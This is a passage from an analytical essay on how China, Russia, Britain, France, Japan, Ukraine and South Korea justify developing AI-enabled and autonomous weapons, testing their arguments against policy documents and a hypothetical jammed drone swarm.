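Most of what outsiders know about intelligentised warfare comes from articles by individual officers and scholars in *PLA Daily* and journals, because the leadership has published little detail. As of 2020, according to Kania, the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, had not issued any policy or strategy on AI. Dahm wrote in War on the Rocks the same year that the Chinese military had been "opaque" about its AI strategy and intentions. The articles show only what individual writers think and what editors were willing to print.

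Chinese authors disagree about who decides to attack, the main question for autonomous weapons. Yuan Yun and colleagues at the PLA's Academy of Military Science sort decisions into three levels. At the tactical level, which includes choosing targets and permitting attacks, they observe that authority is passing to AI at an accelerating rate because machines react so much faster than people. They would give AI command in air and missile defence, but keep people in direct command in politically sensitive or complex situations. At the campaign level, they think AI could take over part of the planning. They argue that people must keep the final say on strategy, including when a war starts and ends.

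Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces puts more weight on people and expects them to remain the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare". Iida found no consensus, and not even a settled Chinese term for decisions that people and AI make together. A Western reader could present China as eager to let machines kill by quoting only Yuan, or as firmly opposed by quoting only Wang.

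There is more agreement about swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate with one another. PLA writers give much the same reasons for them as Americans gave for Replicator: they are cheap, dispersed and expensive to defend against. A 2019 article in *PLA Daily* adds that a swarm can complete its mission after losing some of its drones. These are all reasons to build swarms whether or not the Americans do.

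Some Chinese officers point to the United States. Colonel Liu describes great-power competition as the background to intelligent warfare and cites American plans for AI and unmanned systems as evidence. Chinese authors often use American statements this way.

*The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, carries more weight than an article but less than an order from Xi. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, argues that the 2020 edition made intelligentised warfare the dominant model of future conflict. "Codifying" is probably too strong a word, since officers learn from a textbook but are not bound by it.

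Mayer finds that the textbook presents AI as a way to speed up centralised decisions, so that senior leaders can watch operations in detail. If Mayer is right, this counts against Work's guess that authoritarian governments would drift towards full automation.

### The offer of rules

The other half of the Chinese position is diplomatic. In April 2018, at a CCW meeting in Geneva, China said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2018), which campaigns for a treaty, then counted 26 states in favour of a ban, including only one permanent member of the UN Security Council, China. But the Chinese proposal did not cover development, so states could still have designed, built and stored the weapons.

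In December 2021, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used its position paper on *Regulating Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* to ask "countries, especially major countries" to refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage". It also called for human control of weapons and self-restraint in research. The ministry repeated the request about military advantage in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*, which it sent to the United Nations and posted in April 2025, asking states to hold back "while enhancing their legitimate defense capabilities".

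In 2019 China's State Council office accused the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority", and two years later the Foreign Ministry used similar wording when it asked major countries not to seek "absolute military advantage". As a major country, China is formally covered by that request, but a state that describes itself as far behind gives up nothing in practice by promising not to be absolutely ahead. The word "absolute" also allows an ordinary lead, such as the "first-mover advantage" the State Council wanted in 2017.

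In August 2022, China's diplomats set out the ban in more detail in their *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. They proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and that each state regulate "acceptable" ones in its own way, warning that a general prohibition might undermine countries' "legitimate defense capabilities". They suggested the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as a model for the ban. The proposal could go further than China's 2018 position, because the diplomats now wrote of prohibiting the weapons and not only their use. However, the laser protocol forbids using or transferring blinding lasers but not developing them.

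### A swarm drone under China's definition

China's case depends on which weapons count as unacceptable. Its delegation listed five defining features in 2018 and repeated them almost word for word in 2022. Kania, writing in Lawfare about the 2018 paper, noted that these features exclude many weapons from the category.

Suppose soldiers launch fifty small armed drones towards a stretch of coast to find and hit armoured vehicles. Jamming cuts the radio links to the operators, but each drone carries on, recognises a vehicle with its own camera and dives at it. No one can call off the attack. If an operator had not already picked out the vehicles, this is an autonomous weapon under both the Pentagon's definition and the Red Cross's.

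| Feature | China's wording | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | "sufficient lethal payload" | Yes, it carries a warhead |
| Autonomy | No human control "during the entire process of executing a task" | Doubtful, since people chose the area, the kind of target and the moment of launch |
| Impossibility of termination | "there is no way to terminate the operation" | Only while the jamming lasts, and not if the maker fits a timer that aborts the attack |
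| Indiscriminate killing | Attacks "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" | No, it looks for armoured vehicles |
| Evolution | Learns in the field to a degree "exceeding human expectations" | No, if its recognition software stays fixed after training |

The diplomats proposed the ban for weapons with "all of the five characteristics", so it would not cover a weapon that lacks even one. The drone clearly lacks two and arguably lacks four. Kania points out that no military seems to want a weapon that nobody can ever stop, and that an indiscriminate weapon would already break the law of armed conflict. The fourth characteristic excludes even the PLA's own idea of an AI weapon, because the 2011 dictionary requires such a weapon to "distinguish" targets.

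The drone does not count as acceptable either, because acceptable weapons under the 2022 paper are "always under human control" and can be suspended by people at any time. No one can control or suspend a drone that has lost its link. The proposal therefore does not clearly cover the kind of weapon that armed forces most want to make autonomous, one that keeps working when the enemy jams it.

The gap may be an accident of early drafting. The diplomats wrote that the features of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" the five, and invited more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, so they may have meant the list as a starting point. China's general principles are stricter than its proposed ban. The 2021 position paper says that weapons "must be under human control", which would rule out the jammed drone if China enforced it. The ministry's next demand is weaker, requiring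 only that "efforts must be made" to ensure that people can suspend a weapon at any time.

### The argument of a weaker power

A Chinese official could argue that American policy has allowed autonomous weapons since 2012, and that Paparo's "unmanned hellscape" is planned for waters next to China, while China plans nothing similar off the American coast. The official could add that a weaker power that didn't build swarms would have to face American ones without any of its own, and that China has proposed a binding treaty and human control over weapons, whereas an American national commission advised against a global ban.

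The factual part of this case is strong because it relies on American officials' own words, such as Hegseth's statement that the United States is ahead in military AI. The case also responds to step 4 of the adversary argument. The American commissioners wrote that China would probably break a ban, and Chinese diplomats can reply that nobody has tried one.

It is less clear that China is the weaker power. The PLA may trail in technology and has much less recent experience of war, but the United States said it started Replicator to counter China's advantage in numbers. Near Taiwan, each side can call itself the weaker one by choosing what to compare. The PLA has also had seven years to catch up since the statement that it "lags far behind."

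Whether China's weapons count as defensive also depends on how one sees Taiwan. The 2019 white paper presents China's policy as self-defence but keeps open the option of using force against the island. If an American drone sank a Chinese landing ship, Beijing would see foreign interference in Chinese territory, while Taipei would see defence against invasion. China's 2021 paper opposes using an advantage in AI to undermine other countries' "sovereignty and territorial security", and Beijing would presumably apply this rule to American help for Taiwan.

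In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi (2026) of Peking University writes that both countries fear falling behind. He considers their rivalry worse than a security dilemma because neither country is content with the status quo and both hope that AI will change the balance in their favour. That is a notable concession from a Chinese scholar, and it fits Xi's talk of overtaking better than it fits the official claim that China only responds to rivals.

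The main objection to the diplomatic half of China's case is that its 2022 proposal would leave its own programmes untouched. Even if every state accepted the proposal, the PLA could keep developing swarms and use them in war. Each government would decide "based on their own national situation" how to regulate acceptable weapons. China (2025) also calls the CCW the "most appropriate forum", and the consensus rule there would let China block any limit it disliked.

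Qi defends China's approach as "somewhat more explicitly regulatory" than the American one. As evidence he cites Directive 3000.09, which binds the Pentagon but allows waivers, and Chinese position papers and initiatives written for an international audience. In 2020, Kania knew of no Chinese counterpart to the directive, and suspects that Beijing's proposals are a form of "legal warfare", meant to constrain rivals while leaving its own forces free.

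The evidence fits that suspicion, but it would also fit if diplomats had simply offered what the PLA allowed. Kania observes that no major military will accept serious constraints. China could answer the objection by accepting a definition that covers at least one weapon its own officers want, such as a swarm drone that no one can recall once the enemy has jammed it.

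## How Russia makes the case

On 1 September 2017 President Vladimir Putin said that whoever becomes the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world". The remark is poor evidence that Russia's military AI is an effort to compete with the United States and China, though FPRI (2022), an American think tank, notes that analysts often quote it to explain it that way. Russian officials have since argued for AI weapons much more directly, especially after their invasion of Ukraine, when they could point to enemy drones.

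### The remark of 2017

The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) contains Putin's opening remarks to schoolchildren at a careers event for the first day of term, which more than a million pupils were expected to watch online. He told them that Russia had to compete with countries that had larger populations and better technology. He said he meant competitors, not enemies, because "now is not the time to talk about sad things".

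Putin warned that AI brought threats that were hard to predict, the Associated Press reported. He called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly and promised that Russia would share its know-how. He predicted that future wars would be fought by drones and that a side whose drones had been destroyed would have to surrender. He named no rival in this forecast and did not say that Russia would build weapons that choose their own targets.

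Some observers guessed that Putin was hinting at secret breakthroughs. *In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up* (Bendett, 2018) pointed out that Russia was probably investing about 700 million roubles ($12.5 million) a year in AI, while American and Chinese companies were spending billions. Putin therefore gave up little by offering to share know-how. China had published its national AI plan six weeks before his remark. According to *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025), a comparison of Chinese and Russian military writing, the French researcher Julien Nocetti argues that Putin was responding to that plan. If Nocetti is right, Putin was as worried about falling behind a friendly power as about falling behind a hostile one.

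### Forecasts about NATO

Putin's speeches to his own officials are better evidence of military policy. In November 2019 he told Russia's Security Council that "leading countries" were improving their offensive weapons and that NATO's approach to Russia's borders was a serious concern (commonspace.eu, 2019). At the same meeting, he called for the active use of AI in developing weapons and for a wider range of unmanned attack aircraft, according to the state news agency TASS.

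Puranen and Kukkola write that in 2020 Putin presented AI as a military priority to counter American and NATO advantages. He linked AI to those rivals less directly in his speech to the Defence Ministry's board that December. He said that weapons with AI would "largely determine the battle outcome in the near future", according to TASS's *AI use in controlling weaponry in future will largely determine battle outcome*. But the new weapons he mentioned in "certain foreign armies" were those "based on new physical principles", a Russian term for lasers and similar devices. The Warsaw Institute's *Putin Addresses Generals* (2020) concluded that he and his defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, had the United States and NATO in mind when they spoke of outside threats. NATO was thus the reason for rearming in general, with AI as one of the means.

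Putin claimed that Russia was ahead in nuclear weapons, but he made no such claim about AI. In the Kremlin's *Meeting with senior Defence Ministry officials* (2020), he boasted that some of Russia's strategic weapons were years or even decades ahead of foreign ones. The government's 2019 AI strategy acknowledged that the United States and China led the field.

In November 2021, three months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin made AI a priority in the State Armament Programme, the secret ten-year plan for re-equipping Russia's forces. *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2021), a newsletter from the American defence research organisation CNA, quotes him as saying that AI should bring "a breakthrough in improving combat capabilities of weapons" and that the new systems should be able to counter "potential military threats". A week later he told the planners to take account of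 "all main global tendencies in the development of military hardware", according to Interfax's *New state armaments program should focus on hypersonic systems, AI, robotics*. This second reason would apply even if Russia had no enemies, and is close to the Chinese argument that technology is changing war and an army has to follow.

Putin said that month that Russia had learned to repel "terrorist drone attacks" in Syria, The Moscow Times (2021) reported. The drone threat he described did not come from NATO or Ukraine.

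### The concept of 2022

In July 2022 Russia adopted a concept for developing and using weapons with AI. Katarzyna Zysk, a professor at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, cites a Russian diplomat's speech at the United Nations as evidence that it exists and says that the text appears to be classified (*High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, 2023). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the officials who wrote it cited NATO or Ukraine to justify the weapons.

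Russia had made plans of this kind before the concept. Zysk lists two concepts for military robots from 2014, the year the Pentagon announced the Third Offset. Russia's Defence Ministry set up an AI department in 2021. Each government can point to early plans by the other, so neither can clearly claim that it only responded.

### Hope and fear

Zysk finds that Russian leaders want military AI partly to narrow the gap with the West. They are making an offset claim, since they accept that Russia cannot afford to match the United States and NATO weapon for weapon but expect breakthrough technologies to bring results sooner. Chatham House (2021), a British think tank, found that Russia favoured technologies for disabling an adversary's command and communications, which would suit a weaker force facing an enemy that relies on its networks.

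In articles that Puranen and Kukkola collected, some Russian military writers predict that AI could make weapons five to fifteen times more effective, a range so wide that it is hard to plan with. Puranen and Kukkola caution that Russian authors seldom explicitly call AI an asymmetric answer to the West, and that this description comes mostly from Western scholars.

As with the Third Offset, rivals can buy the same commercial technology, and NATO countries have far more money to spend on it than Russia does.

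The other motive is fear that rivals will use AI to exploit new weaknesses. Zysk reports that Russian officials worry about losing a conflict before it has openly begun. Russian military writers also fear that AI could help an enemy destroy Russia's nuclear forces or kill its leaders in a first strike. Such a strike would remove the threat of retaliation on which Russian security depends.

This is a serious worry for a country that relies so heavily on nuclear weapons, but it is mostly about military AI, not autonomous weapons. The danger would come from software that searches satellite images for missile launchers and helps aim long-range missiles at them. Russian drone swarms would do little to stop this, while better-protected command posts and launchers that are harder to find would do more. The argument for autonomous weapons therefore fails at step 3, the claim that having them would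 remove the disadvantage.

Zysk concludes that Russian leaders see AI "not as a choice, but as a necessity". The wording is hers, not an official's, though it resembles the American phrase "may be compelled".

### What the war changed

After February 2022, Russian officials could point to the war in Ukraine instead of relying on forecasts. In a speech to the Defence Ministry's board that Zysk cites, Putin referred to the use of drones in Ukraine and called for AI-enabled drones that could find and strike targets, including in swarms. He argued that the most effective weapons were those that worked quickly and almost automatically.

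Andrei Belousov, who replaced Shoigu as defence minister in May 2024, made the case more fully that August at Army-2024, Russia's main arms fair. He listed four conditions for success in modern war, including AI for managing forces and tactics built around drones and robots. The Moscow Times' *Russian Defense Minister Says Robots, AI Key to Defeating West* (2024) quotes him describing the invasion as an "armed confrontation between Russia and the collective West".

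A day later the ministry published a statement about the explosive uncrewed boats that Ukraine had used to sink and damage Russian warships in the Black Sea. Colonel Vasiliy Yelistratov, head of the ministry's AI department, said Russia was working on ways to counter the boats' "intellectual" systems. "The best car thief is one who installs car alarms," he said (Russian Defence Ministry, 2024). His point was that by developing its own AI-equipped robots, Russia was also learning how to defeat other countries' robots.

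Yelistratov argued that building robotic boats teaches a country to defend against them. The usual adversary argument would have been that Russia needed the boats because Ukraine had them. His reasoning has some merit, since engineers who have trained a drone to recognise ships will have a better idea of how to fool one. But any state could use it to justify developing any weapon as defensive research, and its neighbours would see a new weapon, whatever its purpose.

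It is also doubtful whether the boats count as autonomous weapons. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an April 2026 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the satellite internet service Starlink was critical for Ukraine's sea drones. A boat that depends on a satellite link probably has an operator at the other end. Yelistratov's claim was about AI in a rival's weapons, but he did not say that the boats chose their own targets.

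The war changed the evidence Russia cites more than the enemy it describes. Belousov treats Ukraine's forces as part of the collective West, so in his view each Ukrainian drone confirms what Putin had said about NATO before the invasion. This makes the Russian argument harder to test, because a Russian official can present Ukraine's drones, which show what Ukraine has, as evidence of what NATO intends.

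In December 2024 Belousov announced a separate Russian branch for drones and robots, the Unmanned Systems Forces, which took shape during 2025. Ukraine had set up a branch with almost the same name in 2024. Russia may have copied it, or both armies may have decided independently that they needed a separate branch to train crews and supply them with machines that change every few months.

In December 2025 Belousov told the ministry's year-end meeting that the forces had begun receiving unmanned systems with "automatic target acquisition and autonomous navigation" that year, and that volumes would grow exponentially in 2026, according to TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention*. American officials have not been this open about their own weapons. But Belousov did not quite say that Russia had autonomous weapons, because "target acquisition" can mean that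 a drone locks on to a target its operator has already picked. He justified AI by saying that it would make operations more effective and commanders' decisions more efficient, and he mentioned no rival in TASS's short report.

Six months later, Putin claimed that Russia had reached parity with Ukraine in drones and was ahead in some areas, according to dpa's *Putin denies Ukraine winning drone war* (2026). He was responding to suggestions that Ukraine was winning the drone war, so he had reason to exaggerate.

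### AI and drones in Russian planning

CSIS sorts Russian policy into three layers. The first is the president's decrees, including one Putin signed in May 2024 that sets national goals up to 2030 and lists unmanned systems, autonomous vehicles and AI as critical for competing globally. The second consists of the armament programme and long-term strategies for particular fields, including AI and unmanned aviation. The third is national projects, which turn the strategies into budgets and deadlines. The official in charge of each project answers directly to the president.

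Russia's published draft strategy for unmanned aviation sets a target of about 130,000 drones a year by 2030, and 350,000 by 2035. The government expects to need nearly a million drone specialists by 2030. In February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission on AI whose members include the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the domestic security service. A draft law on AI, published for comment in March, exempts defence and security uses altogether.

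CSIS finds that Russian officials mostly present these plans as civilian, or as useful to both civilians and the military. They write about technological independence and economic growth much more than about enemy weapons. CSIS still thinks the spending is highly likely to strengthen the armed forces, because Russia has a war economy. This is a reasonable inference, but the armament programme, which would settle the question, is classified. Outsiders know only that Putin ordered in June 2025 that the new version focus on the large-scale use of advanced technology, particularly AI.

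Russia has given up, at least for now, on the AI race that Putin seemed to describe in 2017. CSIS reports that Russian developers adapt freely available American, French and Chinese models instead of trying to build the most advanced ones themselves. They also depend on foreign parts. Of 705 AI-related components that CSIS identified in Russian unmanned systems, more than half came from companies based in the United States. Russian planners therefore have good reason to worry about losing access to foreign suppliers, but that is a reason to make chips at home and has little to do with whether a drone should choose its own target.

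### The Russian case and who started the war

A Russian official could argue that NATO has moved closer to Russia's borders and has far more money to spend on weapons. The United States withdrew from treaties on missile defence, intermediate-range missiles and observation flights, so the official could say Moscow has no reason to trust it to keep a new one on autonomous weapons. In Ukraine, Russian troops face drones that Western governments help to pay for, some of which attack without an operator, and Ukrainian jamming cuts the links to Russia's own drones. The official could conclude that a commander who refused to use autonomous weapons in these conditions would lose more soldiers.

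The point about jamming is the strongest, because it rests on conditions at the front rather than a guess about NATO's plans. The point about treaties is incomplete. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles after accusing Russia of deploying a missile that broke it, and its NATO allies backed the accusation. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. This record supports step 4, that no reliable agreement could limit both sides, but Russia is partly responsible.

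The main objection is that Russia cites the drones of a country it invaded. Ukraine built its uncrewed boats and jammers to resist the invasion, and Russia could reduce the threat by withdrawing. The adversary argument is that a state must acquire a weapon because its enemy has one, and that claim is weak when the state could instead stop the attack the enemy's weapon is meant to defeat. An American tribunal at Nuremberg made a similar point in 1949, when it held that there can be no self-defence against self-defence.

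At Army-2024, Belousov blamed the West for the war, repeating the official position that Russia invaded in response to the desire of the United States and its allies "to maintain their dominance". Even if they had that desire, it was not an armed attack on Russia, and it would not explain why Russia had to invade Ukraine.

The objection refutes the claim that Russia as a state had no alternative, but not the whole Russian case. The laws of war apply equally to both sides, so a weapon does not become illegal because an aggressor uses it. A Russian officer whose drones are being jammed also has the same practical reason for autonomy as a Ukrainian one.

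Russia's case also has a timing problem. Putin made AI a priority for new weapons in November 2021, before the full-scale invasion and before Ukraine had used any explosive boats against Russian ships. The threat from Ukraine may have made Russia's programme more urgent, but it cannot be the original reason for it.

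## How Britain, France, Japan, Ukraine, South Korea and India make the case

Britain, France and Japan mostly cite what rivals may do later and the limits they may ignore. Ukraine, South Korea and India can cite enemy drones that have already crossed a front line or border. This evidence is harder to dismiss, but most of it concerns drones in general and does not show that a rival's drones choose their own targets.

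### Britain

In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the UK Ministry of Defence published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. Introducing it, Ben Wallace, then defence secretary, wrote that AI in its adversaries' hands threatened the country and that Britain must not "cede them a vital advantage".

The ministry relied heavily on the claim that rivals accept fewer limits. Officials first wrote that adversaries' appetite for risk made them "likely" to use AI in ways that Britain would find unacceptable on legal, ethical or safety grounds. A few paragraphs later they wrote that "we know that adversaries will use technology" in unethical and unsafe ways. The only evidence they gave in between was rivals' heavy spending on AI and "claims" that armies had used current wars to test autonomous systems, which does not justify the change from "likely" to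 "know".

The ministry used two examples to show that the threat was "not a hypothetical future but the here and now". One was the S-70 Okhotnik, a 25-ton Russian jet drone with stealth features, and the other was an explosive boat that Houthi forces used to badly damage a Saudi frigate in 2017. The Okhotnik was still in flight tests, and the ministry was repeating Russia's own claim that it had some artificial intelligence. Officials conceded that the Houthi systems might only follow satellite coordinates to a fixed point. Both examples are better evidence of what rivals wanted to build than of any autonomous weapon in service.

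The ministry also warned that Britain could fall behind "our allies and competitors". An ally's progress can't justify a weapon in the way an enemy's can, so part of the British worry seems to be about influence and keeping up with American forces.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, safe, responsible* (2022), a policy statement that accompanied its AI strategy, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The limit is loose because, much like the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase leaves open whether a person must choose each target or only the area. The ministry also rejected a "race to the bottom" and said it might support new ways of verifying how states use autonomy in weapons.

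UK ministers later made a more cautious claim about rivals. In the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, they wrote that "some adversaries may seek to misuse" advanced AI, which is much easier to defend than a claim that they will. They also wrote that accountability for military effects can never pass to a machine.

In the UK Government's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025), three outside reviewers called Russia an immediate threat and China a "sophisticated and persistent challenge". They thought Britain's competitors "unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards" with new technologies, from quantum computing to engineered pathogens, but gave no example of a competitor's autonomous weapon. They recommended an immediate shift towards autonomy because it would make British forces more accurate and lethal, and their equipment cheaper, which are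 reasons that do not depend on whether competitors behave ethically.

The UK government accepted all 62 recommendations. In June 2026 it set aside over £5 billion over four years for autonomous systems, including uncrewed vessels and fighter jets, in *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026). It justified the sum partly by citing NATO's warning that Russia could be ready to use force against the alliance by the end of the decade, a forecast about Russia's army as a whole. Officials added in the plan's announcement, *UK drone transformation to strengthen armed forces*, that Ukraine was using roughly 200,000 drones a month and that attackers launched 700 a day at the height of the Iran war.

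Britain now draws on evidence from the war in Ukraine. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) report in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, signed an agreement in August giving Britain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. This supports the case for drones better than Russia's Okhotnik did. It gives less support to the case that drones should choose whom to attack, and British planners still assume a person will decide. POST, the office that briefs Parliament on science, describes a hypothetical drone raid on an island base, in which a new targeting network passes data to a headquarters and human "deciders" confirm the threat.

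Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. They warn that Britain's reliance on American technology carries its own risks, and report that some policymakers fear a foreign "kill switch". For those policymakers, dependence on an ally is also a reason to build weapons at home.

### France

The French government rules out fully autonomous weapons but continues research on autonomy, partly in case an enemy does not hold back. Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, said in April 2019 that France would not leave decisions of life and death to a machine acting beyond all human control. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a comparison by students at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that her ministry's AI task force argued the same year that without AI the country would miss a technological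 turning point and lose its operational advantage. The task force's argument was about keeping up, and it would apply to any advanced army, friendly or not.

Parly asked the Defence Ethics Committee, an advisory body of officers, officials and academics, to work out where to draw the line on autonomy in lethal weapons. Its April 2021 opinion distinguished two categories. The committee defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its operating rules, especially those for attacking targets, beyond the framework its users have set, and can act without the military command assessing the situation. It advised France to renounce these weapons because they would break the chain of command, offer no assurance of complying with the law of war and violate soldiers' own ethics.

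The other category is lethal weapons with some autonomous functions. Commanders may use them, even to identify and attack targets, as long as they have assessed the situation and the weapon stays within the framework they set.

The fifty swarm drones used above to test China's proposal are probably not fully autonomous weapons under the French definition, because commanders set the framework for the attack and the drones never rewrite their own rules. France has therefore given up a weapon that few armed forces want and kept the option of swarms like this one, which many do want. Its ban has much the same weakness as China's, although the committee's demand that a commander first assess the situation does restrict sending drones into an area nobody has looked at.

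The committee supported continued research on autonomy so that France would not fall behind scientifically, and so that French forces could defend themselves if an enemy state or a terrorist group used fully autonomous weapons against French troops or civilians. This adversary argument was a forecast, and the committee named no rival. It was also more modest than the American argument, since the committee concluded only that France should know how to defeat such weapons, not that France might have to build them.

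Other countries may find it hard to tell such research from a weapons programme, as with the robotic boats that Colonel Yelistratov defended in Russia. The French limit is not binding either, since the committee's opinion is advice and the minister's promise is a policy that a successor could reverse. Still, the promise is useful to other governments, because France would now have to change its policy publicly to field such weapons.

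France has invested in military AI more broadly. Grantland and colleagues report that it set up a defence AI agency in 2024, plans to invest €2 billion by 2030 and has an agreement with the French company Mistral for AI models and software. French officials justify the spending on the grounds of effectiveness, protection of their own troops and compliance with the law of war. Like the British, they also want to depend less on foreign suppliers, a concern unrelated to an enemy's weapons.

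### Japan

Japan's defence ministry published its first basic policy on AI in July 2024. The Associated Press reported that the ministry wanted to cope with a shortage of personnel and keep up with China, the United States and other countries. The United States is Japan's ally, so this is another case of a state comparing itself with friends as well as rivals.

In the year to March 2024, Japan's Self-Defense Forces hired about 10,000 people, roughly half their target. The defense ministry chose seven areas for AI, among them detecting targets, supporting commanders and operating uncrewed systems. The lack of recruits becomes an argument for offsetting a rival's strength only when combined with the size of China's forces, since a country with no enemies could simply have a smaller force. In its National Defense Strategy of December 2022, the government called China's military activity the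 greatest strategic challenge Japan had ever faced, also cited threats from North Korea and Russia, and planned to spend about a trillion yen on uncrewed systems over five years.

Japan bases its forecast on what the Chinese military writes about itself. The defence ministry's annual white papers follow China's plans for intelligentised warfare, and the ministry's think tank publishes studies of the subject, including Iida's. These researchers read Chinese sources closely. But Iida found that Chinese officers disagree about how much to leave to machines, so their articles are much better evidence that China's military will use more AI than that it will field weapons without human control.

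The policy that followed resembles Replicator, except that Japan would be defending its own territory. In its 2026 budget the government set aside about 100 billion yen for SHIELD, a coastal defence system with large numbers of air, surface and underwater drones, which it wants in place by March 2028. As with Taiwan, the reasoning depends on ships and geography, since any invasion fleet would have to pass these drones to reach Japan's south-western islands.

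Japan kept a firmer limit than Britain. Its diplomats have said that it has no intention of developing lethal weapons that work without human involvement. In June 2025 its defense ministry issued guidelines that require the country's developers to classify AI equipment by risk and bar them from developing such weapons.

Public opinion probably helps to explain the promise. Japan's constitution renounces war, and governments have long had to present every new weapon as purely defensive. Bernhard Seidl's chapter in Bächle and Bareis's collection studies how people in Japan both legitimise and contest autonomous weapons. His illustrations include one headed "We don't need 'killer robots' in this world!" and another of Astro Boy, the kindly robot hero of a postwar comic. Bächle and Bareis argue that governments respond partly to pictures of these weapons. The Japanese public has unusually many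 such pictures, and some show robots as friends.

### Ukraine and the jammed radio link

Ukraine's rival, Russia, has invaded it. Ukrainian officials make present-threat claims, such as the one about the V2U, but their main reason for autonomy is that Russia jams their drones. The small drones that pilots steer through a video headset and crash into a target show most clearly how jamming pushes an army towards autonomous weapons.

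1. The pilot depends on two radio links. One carries commands to the drone and the other carries pictures back.
2. A jammer on the target drowns out the commands with noise, and it becomes more effective as the drone approaches. In open air the strength of a signal falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 8 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 200 metres from it, the noise arrives (8,000 ÷ 200)² = 1,600 times as strong as the commands.
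3. The pictures fail at about the same moment for a different reason. As the drone dives, hills and trees come between it and the pilot, so the screen may go blank in the last seconds even if nobody is jamming.
4. Engineers therefore add a small computer. While the link still works, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen. The computer follows that patch of the image and steers the drone into it, and the pilot is no longer needed.
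5. The enemy responds with stronger jammers, so that the link fails before the pilot can see a vehicle to mark. Now the drone is useful only if its software can find a vehicle by itself, in an area the pilot chose before launch.

A semi-autonomous drone becomes an autonomous weapon between the fourth and fifth steps. An army can make that change with a software update, without any minister deciding to build such weapons.

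The gains are large even for the simpler technique. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that on-board guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, cutting the number needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. These figures are rough and vary with the weather, the target and the enemy's jammers. But if they are even half right, a commander short of drones and pilots has a strong reason to want on-board guidance.

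Jamming is a much better reason to let a drone finish an attack than to let it choose the target. The fourth step above solves the jamming problem whenever the pilot can see the target before losing the link. Both armies also fly drones on fibre-optic cables, which can't be jammed by radio, but the cable adds weight, snags and limits range, so it doesn't suit every attack. Letting the drone choose its target is the best answer only when the target is far away, well protected by jammers and not visible to the pilot in advance.

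Ukraine's argument is, strictly speaking, an offset claim, because Russia's advantage is its jammers and larger supply of soldiers. Russian units face Ukrainian jamming too, which is why the two armies have similar drones.

Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital affairs, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". In the same report Yaroslav Honchar, a lieutenant colonel who helped to found a Ukrainian drone unit, said that military leaders prohibited fully independent lethal weapons and that Ukraine had not crossed that line "yet", stressing the word. The reported attack by ten autonomous drones near Bakhmut about a year later suggests that Ukrainian forces did cross it in at least one place. Allies also helped to spread technology that comes close to full autonomy. In July 2025 the drone software company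 Auterion announced that it would send Ukraine 33,000 Pentagon-funded guidance kits that let a drone follow a marked target through jamming.

A practical limit may have outlasted the official one. The Russian and Ukrainian armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so software that recognises a tank does not identify which side it belongs to. Before a unit releases drones to search for targets, it has to be sure that no friendly vehicles are in the area. This is possible well behind Russian lines, but releasing the drones near the front is risky.

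### South Korea

On 26 December 2022, five small North Korean drones flew into South Korea. South Korean forces fired about a hundred rounds without bringing any down, and an attack aircraft sent after them crashed. The military later admitted that one drone had entered the no-fly zone around the president's office in Seoul.

Three months later, the South Korean government announced its Defence Innovation 4.0 plan to build forces around AI and move in stages from remote-controlled machines to semi-autonomous and then autonomous ones. In September 2023 it also opened a Drone Operations Command. Officials were already working on the innovation plan before the drone incursion, but the incursion gave the government a public failure to cite in support of it.

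The incursion was weak evidence for autonomous weapons. The five drones were there to take photographs, and nobody showed that they chose targets or could attack. South Korea lacked a way to detect and shoot down small aircraft that day. South Korea's case for autonomy is strongest in defence, because Seoul lies within about 50 kilometres of the border and would have very little time to react to a large raid.

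Most public evidence of North Korea's AI weapons comes from North Korea itself. State media reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI and had called for such technology to have top priority. Kim has a strong incentive to exaggerate, but the claim is more plausible than it would have been a few years ago because North Korean troops have fought for Russia in a war fought heavily with drones. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge.

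South Korean planners also say autonomous weapons can offset North Korea's advantage in troops, which may be their best argument. South Korea's forces had shrunk to about 450,000 by mid-2025 because fewer young men reach military age each year, while the North is thought to have well over a million soldiers.

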